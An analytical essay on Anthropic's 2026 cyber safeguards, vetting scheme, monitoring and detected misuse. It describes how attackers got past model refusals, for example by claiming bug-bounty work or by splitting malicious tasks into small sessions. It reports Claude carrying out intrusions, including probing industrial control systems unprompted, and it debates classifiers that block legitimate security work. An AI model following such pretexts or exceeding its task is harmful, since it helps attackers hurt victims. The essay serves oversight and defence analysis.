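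Anthropic's explanation is also relevant to the cyber blocks. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the company argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to learn its limits, while a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly and causes very few false positives.

If that is right, moving from silent monitoring to visible blocking has a drawback beyond the interruptions. An attacker notices a block immediately, unlike the February probes, so the company has reason to block a wider range of requests, including more legitimate work. Hidden limits on cyber work would be worse for defenders, though, because someone checking a hospital's software could receive a deliberately poor answer and believe the software was safe.

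Anthropic said in the same statement that it was adjusting its biology and cyber classifiers "to trigger less often on harmless requests", but within three weeks it had made the cyber classifier trigger more often. The statement is quoted in a discussion titled *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

### Stricter blocking after the Amazon report

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable's safeguards and have the model identify several vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit for one of them.

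Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. Opus 4.8 and two models from other companies could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Opus 4.6 and the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

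Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say by how much. By its own account, ordinary programmers were interrupted more often to stop Fable 5 from doing something that much weaker models could do. A flagged request would even go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. The change makes more sense as a way to satisfy the government and get the model back on sale than as protection against those particular vulnerabilities.

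Anthropic defended the general practice as a "safety margin", in which it knowingly blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A wide margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only slightly, or only for one kind of request, so the material they unlock is probably harmless anyway. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as one of these limited jailbreaks. Anthropic says the US testing body CAISI, which examined both the old and new safeguards, agreed that they were extremely strong.

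This is a reasonable argument for having a margin, but it doesn't establish how wide the margin should be. Each time the margin widens, it blocks more defensive work, and the benefit shrinks as the newly blocked requests become more clearly harmless. Choosing the width well would require figures for both effects, and Anthropic published neither in its June and July explanations.

In July Anthropic proposed a five-level scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, partly so that governments and developers could agree on when a finding deserves a response. One measure is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and a finding that scores zero on it is rated "Informational", the lowest level. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is correct, that finding would probably have received this rating, and under the scale Anthropic would have had little reason to tighten the classifier.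 However, Anthropic can raise a rating at its discretion.

### Blocking on the models of autumn 2026

Anthropic has since narrowed some of the blocks. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, customers can scan source code for vulnerabilities, sort through security problems and write secure code. The classifiers mainly target exploit generation, penetration testing and the search for flaws in binaries (compiled programs).

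The distinction between source code and binaries is a practical substitute for checking permission, because a classifier can detect which kind of file it has been given. A company normally has the source code of its own software, whereas someone attacking a commercial product often has only the binary. The test is imperfect, since anyone can read open-source code, and defenders often have to examine products whose makers don't share the source.

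The table summarises Anthropic's help pages, the first two columns from October and the third from July.

| | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 and 5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cyber targets | Exploits, malware and attack tools | Exploits, penetration testing, scanning of binaries | Prohibited and high-risk dual use |
| Routine security work | Possible, with "high fallback rates" | Allowed, including scanning source code | Outside the two blocked categories |
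| Flagged request in Anthropic's apps | Goes to Opus 4.8 | Goes to Opus 4.8 | Blocked |

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns of high fallback rates and tells security workers to expect interruptions even when they do ordinary work.

After a switch, the user sees a notice, and the app labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the flagged text is still in the conversation, the next message may trigger the same switch. If a customer has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

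API developers have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code and a reason for stopping. A program that checks only the code could mistake a block for a finished answer. An automated security scan could then leave part of a system unchecked without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's billing rules give a rough idea of how accurate the cyber classifier is. Opus 5.5 has four kinds of classifier: for cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic charges for a request blocked before any answer appears if one of the last three blocked it, because those three had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for the equivalent cyber blocks. The cyber classifier therefore had the highest false-positive rate of the four, which fits the general difficulty of telling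 attack from defence, although the help page doesn't give the rate.

Anthropic's biology blocks also began very broad, and their revision shows how a company can reduce false positives without simply letting more requests through. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in detail and asking experts for comments, and introduced the new version in August. The same method should help with cyber requests, though it can't determine who owns the target.

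Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are again the same model, and the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its strong cyber and biology safeguards.

Test scores show how much now depends on such safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page, gives results for two cybersecurity tests.

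| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |

With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 did better on both tests than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released only to vetted organisations in September. Anyone can buy Opus 5.5, so its safeguards are the main thing keeping those abilities from ordinary customers. The page doesn't give scores on these tests for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 with safeguards on, which would show how much of the ability customers can still use.

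It does include one such comparison outside cybersecurity. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point difference to Fable's safeguards. The safeguards probably hinder security work much more.

Complaints continued in November. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a senior product engineer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in a personal project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer finished the analysis with an open-weight model from another developer. The engineer published a blog post about the incident on 19 November, and it received more than 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News.

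The engineer did not name the Claude model. If it was Opus 5 or 5.5, the block seems to contradict Anthropic's assurance that customers can scan source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic had told users to expect such interruptions with Fable models.

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 12 November explicitly permits security research on systems the customer owns or operates. Under the policy, a block does not by itself mean the customer has broken the rules. KIberblick pointed out that the technology, not the rules, caused the engineer's problem, because the filter could not determine whose project it was.

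## Who may use the strongest cyber abilities

Automatic blocks depend on what a customer types, so they can stop a hospital's security team as easily as someone attacking the hospital. From April 2026, Anthropic also based access on who the customer was. It limited its strongest model to selected organisations and set up a scheme to relax the blocks on other models for people it had vetted.

### Two exploits against 181

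On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, mainly because it was so good at writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Opus 4.6 on flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Firefox's developers had fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned them into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, which usually means that an exploit is close.

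The 181 successes probably came from 250 attempts, which would match the rates in the model's system card: 181 is 72.4% of 250, and 210 (181 plus 29) is 84%. If so, nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs. The target was also easier than a real browser, because it imitated one Firefox process without the sandbox that normally confines an attacker who has taken over a web page. So the model had become very reliable at turning a good flaw into a working exploit, but it had not found 181 separate ways into Firefox.

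A broader test gives better evidence of general skill. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5, full control of the program, on ten separate, fully patched targets. Although ten in 7,000 is a low rate, a single success may be enough for an attacker.

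Users also needed little skill to get exploits from the model. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find, overnight, a flaw that would let them run code on another machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. One exploit that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the computer took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In February, Anthropic had worried that a model might help low-skilled attackers in this way, but Opus 4.6 mostly could not, because it could rarely finish an exploit by itself.

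### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to members of a new scheme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides the company, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times the price of Opus 4.6.

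The scheme gave defenders a head start, which they had not had when Opus 4.6 went on general sale. The head start mattered more this time because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. If everyone had received the model in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while maintainers were still fixing them. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in a blog post that day, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

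The drawback is that Anthropic decides who counts as a defender worth helping first. Starting with organizations like Apple and the Linux Foundation is sensible because their fixes reach a huge number of people, but a small company with its own software gains nothing directly from those fixes. The head start is also temporary. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not restrict them.

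Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations to the project. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone, with a broad filter on its cyber abilities, so the public went without a Mythos-class model for about two months.

In August Anthropic tried sharing Mythos 5's results without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model. A customer of a security product might instead receive a list of patches suggested by Mythos 5 without being able to prompt it. Claude Security, the code scanner from February, began to use Mythos 5 on the same principle.

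This should make it much harder to get an exploit out of the model. It does less to hide vulnerabilities, because a suggested patch shows where the flaw is. Anthropic relies on customers to scan only code they own, and on partners to check that the model stays within its task.

### The Cyber Verification Program

For everyone else who does security work, Anthropic created the Cyber Verification Program (CVP). At first the CVP had one level of access, which was free and covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. Approved customers could do high-risk dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but prohibited uses stayed blocked. In July Anthropic aimed to decide applications within two business days, and it offered an appeal form because it expected to reject some eligible people by mistake.

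On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level with three and added Mythos models to all of them. The table is based on Anthropic's current help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to test them.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
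| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every other applicant for that tier, including any foreign electricity company that applies. Defense Access is meant to be enough for most operators of critical infrastructure.

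The new tiers greatly loosened access to Mythos. In April, about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. Six months later, an individual bug hunter with a paid plan could apply for a newer Mythos model. Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days, and has since cut that target to two days. The Defense tier still blocks work outside its scope, so it doesn't give the bug hunter everything the early Glasswing partners had.

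### What applicants have to show

An individual needs a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of the security work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it protects its accounts in specified ways.

For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the applicant. A testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without one has to meet all of these conditions:

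- at least a year since it registered as a business
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months

A company's in-house red team has to prove that the company runs a real security programme, for example with an audit certificate or a paid bug bounty at least a year old. It also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

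That last condition addresses permission, which a probe can't verify. Anthropic still takes the customer's word about each test, but the customer is now a named organisation that could lose its access. It therefore has much more reason to be truthful than an unknown account that claims permission in a prompt.

Vetting makes approved accounts worth stealing, so Anthropic requires customers to use a second login factor and to replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense customers need a login method that resists phishing and may no longer use long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

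### What stays blocked for everyone

Some activities are banned in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The ban on stated malicious intent will mostly catch people who reveal their purpose. The denial-of-service ban also affects honest testers, who may want to know whether a client's website would withstand such an attack.

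In July, Anthropic's examples of prohibited use were mass data theft and writing ransomware, which are techniques or tools. The current list is mostly outcomes, and Specialized Access covers research into "the highest-severity techniques". Anthropic therefore seems to let a few organisations do some work that they could not previously get permission for through an ordinary CVP application.

Anthropic can also turn down an applicant who has done nothing wrong. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives several grounds for refusal, including doubts about the applicant's identity and a main business other than cyber defence. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

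### What unverified customers may still do

Customers do not need vetting to use Claude for reviewing code for security, modeling threats, patching known problems, looking for vulnerabilities in their own source code and sorting security alerts. These tasks cover most of what an ordinary software company does to protect its products.

Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt malware analysis and the validation of exploits, and tells professionals who are blocked to apply for approval. Yet its July scheme for Fable 5 classed malware analysis as benign, so a malware analyst may have to prove their identity to do work that Anthropic considers harmless. Even approved members may run into refusals and blocks on permitted work, according to the current page.

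### Did this keep the February promise?

When it announced the probes, Anthropic promised to work with security researchers on the friction that blocking would cause. OpenAI already had a vetting scheme by then, while Anthropic had only this promise. With the CVP, Anthropic has now kept much of it. The program is free, its first tier is open to individuals, and anyone turned down can reapply after seven days. It should serve a company with a few security staff and orderly paperwork reasonably well. Published figures on applications, refusals and how often approved members are still blocked would show whether it works as well in practice.

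Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, which includes confirming a vulnerability but not developing exploits. The two can be hard to separate, because the usual way to confirm a serious flaw is to write something that uses it. A researcher whose proof goes beyond what Defense Access allows cannot apply for a higher tier as an individual.

By default, approval covers only internal work, meaning an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. Anyone who tests clients' systems, including a freelancer, needs a separate approval for that service and can be removed for serving clients without it. A one-person firm also can't meet the requirement for two certified testers, so it needs a credential such as a recent CVE credit to get Red Team Access.

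Defense Access doesn't require a certificate or an employer, so a student who already does some security research could plausibly qualify. Beginners learn exploit development by practising, but Red Team Access goes to organisations whose staff can already show certifications, published work or past reports. A beginner can use it only as a member of the team named in an approved organisation's application. Other beginners will have to practise with other tools, perhaps an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

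Access for customers who use Claude through another company has depended on that company's arrangements. In July, the CVP was closed to users of Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that offer Claude, and it worked on only some of the coding tools and other products built on the model. By December, Google's cloud customers could apply for every tier, but most Bedrock customers still could not, because Bedrock did not support human review of safety flags. Users of a coding tool need an enrolment link from its maker. If the maker hasn't joined, they can apply directly to Anthropic, but the approval won't carry over to the tool.

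Companies that build security products on Claude also had to wait. In October Anthropic accepted applications for services in which the applicant's own staff operate the model. It has since begun accepting defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It still doesn't accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

### Monitoring data that Anthropic does not keep

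The CVP normally requires customers to let Anthropic keep their data for a time. But some large customers have zero data retention, under which Anthropic discards each request and answer after analysing them.

Under zero retention, a probe can still score an exchange while the model writes its response, but Anthropic can't compare that exchange with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Each variation may look like an isolated odd request, but together they are obviously an attack.

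From 9 June, Anthropic therefore required conversations with Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, to be stored for 30 days on every platform. By default no employee could read them, but a small group of reviewers could open those that Anthropic's automated systems had flagged. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access.

Many businesses disliked the rule, some for legal reasons. A bank or law firm may have to control exactly who sees privileged documents or inside information, even during a safety check. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to give way. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic got most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

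On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop attack tools or the use of stolen passwords. When they find something, they alert the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation. The customer must provide the staff to handle these alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

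EFS works much better when the customer is the victim than when the customer is the attacker. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials to run attacks through Claude, the bank has good reason to act on the alert. But if the customer is running the attacks, the alert goes to the attacker. Limiting EFS to eligible organisations reduces this risk, because large regulated companies are unlikely to run criminal campaigns. A dishonest employee on the team that receives the alerts would still be a problem.

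In August, OpenAI announced its own system, which would send the company a narrow safety signal without revealing the conversation, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The signal would give OpenAI a little more information about a customer that can't be trusted to investigate itself.

EFS was unavailable for most of the autumn. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the start of the public beta on 24 November. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable and join the CVP with zero data retention. Some organisations could therefore work under relaxed cyber blocks with no stored record of what they did. Anthropic had vetted them, but an intruder in one of their accounts would have faced less filtering and no search for patterns across earlier requests.

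### Limiting cyber training in Opus 5

Anthropic can also control access to an ability by leaving it out of the model. It experimented with this on Opus 4.7 and reportedly chose to limit cyber training in Opus 5 as well. Such a limit applies to every customer on every platform, and a jailbreak, false identity or stolen account cannot unlock an ability the model never learned.

A model may learn cyber skills even if its developer doesn't teach them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. The abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which customers pay for. Leaving cyber exercises out of training probably slows the growth of these abilities, but can't stop it unless the company also gives up some progress in programming. By October Anthropic was describing Opus 5.5,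 the next Opus model, as "our most capable cyber model yet", and relying on filters and the CVP to control who could use those abilities.

### The November pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the risk of someone using AI for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

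The pause had already delayed some launches. It put safeguards before release, whereas in February Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 to everyone at once and said that it might add blocking later. In the passage, Amodei gave neither an end date for the pause nor an error rate that the classifiers would have to reach. He wrote about misuse in general, so the biology filters may be part of the reason for the delay.

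The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic could still offer a new model to vetted customers first, as it did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic already promises CVP members "new models moving forward" in the program's October terms.

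## What misuse was detected after the announcement

It was already publicly known that attackers had gotten past Anthropic's safeguards when Amodei wrote in November that the company's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic found some of these attacks itself, and outsiders found others, often because the attackers had been careless with their files.

### The theft of Mexican government data

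On 25 February 2026, 20 days after the launch of Opus 4.6, the Israeli security company Gambit published evidence that an unknown hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Among the alleged victims, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems.

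Gambit had found the hacker's conversations with Claude, which show how the hacker got past the model's refusals. The hacker claimed to be working under an official bug bounty program. Claude questioned the instructions to delete logs, replying that honest bug hunters document what they do. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan, which it followed. Check Point Research (2026) counted 1,088 prompts from the hacker, which led to 5,317 commands.

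The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from one of the intrusions, at Monterrey's water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes Claude as the intrusion's main technical executor. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude identified a server connected to the industrial control systems, although the hacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems. Claude tried and failed to guess the server's password, and Dragos found no sign that the hacker reached the control systems.

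An Anthropic representative said the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The representative added that Opus 4.6 included probes that could disrupt misuse. This went slightly further than the 5 February announcement, in which probes only flagged misuse, though the representative may have meant that a flag could lead to a ban.

The remark does not show how well the probes worked. The campaign began in December, before Opus 4.6 was available, and had ended by mid-February, so most of it must have used earlier models. Anthropic did not claim that a probe had flagged any of the campaign, or that the company had noticed the hacker before Gambit did.

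### Three cases from the September report

Anthropic's fullest account of misuse in 2026 is its threat intelligence report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic released the report on 10 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample of misuse.

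GTG-10007 is the case closest to the concern behind the February safeguards. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it has caught abusing AI.) This group of Chinese speakers, probably based in the city of Changsha, included two undergraduates. They set up Claude agents to search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, write exploits, and test them on the group's own copies of the products. The agents kept working unattended. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the wider effort produced working exploits for several product families.

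The group targeted about 50 organisations. It copied students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity. It did not say whether it had told the makers of the affected products about the flaws.

GTG-20006 was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic tied to a group known publicly as Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, many of them connected to the Ukrainian military or drones. The group stole email from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

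The group's agents also checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuilt any that was detected. When defenders learn to detect a tool, attackers normally have to write a new one. Automating the rewriting removes much of that work. Anthropic disrupted the operation and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

Anthropic suspected that a group of criminals it tracked as GTG-50014 belonged to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The group took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. It also breached another company and gained access to the data of roughly 200 of that company's customers. In one intrusion, the group used a single stolen credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, which leaves little time for a human reviewer to read a flagged conversation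 and act. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted authorities and victims.

These criminals also stole their victims' API keys for AI models and used them to run further attacks. They used one stolen key for about three weeks. A probe should still be able to flag an attack run on a stolen key, but the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name, and closing the account would cut off that customer too. In another case, GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only stolen keys.

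In all three main cases, the attackers had already stolen data when Anthropic banned them. The bans may well have prevented further thefts.

### Opus 4.6 and the probes in the report

Anthropic wrote that the cyber cases involved "Claude Haiku, Sonnet, and Opus models", but it gave no version numbers and did not say which model was used in each case. Some of the attackers may have used Opus 4.6, but nobody outside the company can tell which ones.

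Anthropic also did not credit a probe with detecting any of the cases. It did not say how it first noticed the three cases above, which could have been through a probe, another classifier, a victim's complaint or a tip. It did explain how it found some other misuse. A biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on a dangerous virus, which led to an investigation, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political influence campaign in Kenya. Anthropic may have said less about the cyber cases to avoid helping attackers evade detection, so the missing details don't show that the probes failed.

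Opus 4.6 appears by name only in the part on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Anthropic also accused another Chinese developer, Zhipu, of trying to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up because the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and a rival American model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the rival model's answers.

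This is rare evidence of how people trying to evade the safeguards compared them. It supports Anthropic's claim that Fable's broad blocks deter misuse. It is less informative about Opus 4.6, since safeguards weaker than Fable's can still stop a lot of misuse.

Anthropic also reported finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Fable was on sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and few people had access to Mythos.

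An Iranian group, GTG-30006, used free accounts to build malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests. The safeguards "performed less consistently", in Anthropic's words, when the group split the work into small web-development tasks and spread them over later sessions. Anthropic's refusal tests had not ruled out this weakness.

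### What 13,873 observations say about dangerous attackers

In June, Anthropic published a broader study of the people it had banned. The study used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that provides a common vocabulary for security workers. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as getting into a network, avoiding detection or stealing data.

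*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to the catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Most of the attackers used Claude for preparation, including 560 (67%) who used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or going from one machine to others inside a network they had broken into.

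The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Someone who had built working malware with Claude but had no known victim would then score zero, whereas adding the factors still gives that person a score above zero. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

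Some of the signs that investigators traditionally rely on turned out to be poor guides:

- **Number of techniques.** Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, which means that it accounts for about 7% of the variation.
- **Technical skill.** Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.
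- **Choice of product.** People who used the chatbot, the API or Claude Code had much the same risk.

The stage of the attack was more informative. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The gap is modest, and part of it may come from the scoring method, which seems to give extra weight to such techniques.

Guru and colleagues expect that the best guide to risk in future will be scaffolding, the software that attackers build around a model so that it can carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. Their main example is GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used, but it had the maximum risk score of 100 because Claude ran the commands and made many of the tactical decisions. ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that directs an attack in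 this way.

This kind of attack is probably harder for a probe to detect than a single technique. Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was expanding its probes and classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high risk scores, and was developing other signals for autonomous, multi-step attacks. This description was still vague, but it was more specific than anything the company had said in February about what the probes detect.

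The study can't show whether the Opus 4.6 probes worked, because the model was available only for the last weeks of the period. The researchers attributed the bans to both automated safeguards and human investigation, without saying how many came from each. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The researchers interpreted this mainly as a sign that attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledged that better detection might explain some of the increase.

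### Attacks that outsiders uncovered

As in the Mexican case, outsiders recovered an attacker's records. In *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, security researchers describe more than 1,000 sessions in which an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's programming agent Codex to breach at least 14 companies. The attacker had copied the agents onto someone else's server, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The server's owner noticed, downloaded everything and gave it to the researchers.

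The logs contain nine policy violations raised by Claude and one by Codex, so the visible safeguards rarely interrupted someone who was breaking into companies. The researchers themselves triggered several Claude policy violations while building a tool to analyse the logs.

This reflects poorly on Anthropic's safeguards in general, but it isn't evidence against the February probes, because the attacker's Claude model was Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6. The logs also came from the attacker's side, so they wouldn't show a silent alert to Anthropic.

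Researchers found other operations through servers exposed to the internet. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes one that used Claude Code to help steal passwords and keys, with more than 900 successful exploits. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* covers a ransomware group whose 28 chat sessions with Cursor's AI agent were on one such server. Cursor offers models from several companies, so that case may not have involved Claude.

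Gambit found that a suspected ransomware operator had used Claude Code during intrusions at six organisations in late June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. This was more than two months after Anthropic made automatic blocking standard on Opus 4.7. The case shows that the blocks had not stopped attackers from using Claude Code in real intrusions. However, Claude Code can run on several models, including older ones, so this attacker may not have got past the newest blocks.

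### How many attackers did Anthropic miss?

The 832 banned accounts could belong to most of the people who used Claude for attacks that year or to a small fraction of them. A higher number of bans would not settle this, because it could result from better detection, more attackers, or the same people opening new accounts.

The cases that outsiders find could help. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Anthropic could treat its own detections as the first catch and the outsiders' as the second. If it had caught *a* attackers, outsiders had found *b*, and *c* were on both lists, the total would be roughly

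*a* × *b* / *c*

To use invented figures, if Anthropic had detected 800 cases and outsiders had found 20, including 5 that Anthropic had already detected, the estimated total would be 3,200, and Anthropic would have caught a quarter of them. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, which is doubtful here. Careless attackers are probably easier for everyone to find, which would make the estimate of Anthropic's share too high. Attackers whom Anthropic bans quickly leave fewer records for outsiders to find, which would make it too low. Even a rough estimate would be useful, but Anthropic has not published how many of the outsiders' cases it had already detected.

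To measure what the probes added, Anthropic would have to compare how much misuse its staff caught in the same traffic with and without the probes' alerts. It could do this without leaving any customers unmonitored by using past conversations it already knows to be malicious. It has published no such comparison for the cyber probes.

Another problem is that Anthropic reports on itself. Check Point Research noted that independent researchers disputed the company's account of GTG-1002 because it included no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that others could look for. The September report does include such traces for many of its cases, and Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Outsiders can therefore check some of what Anthropic says about the attackers, but they still can't check which safeguard caught them or how long it took.

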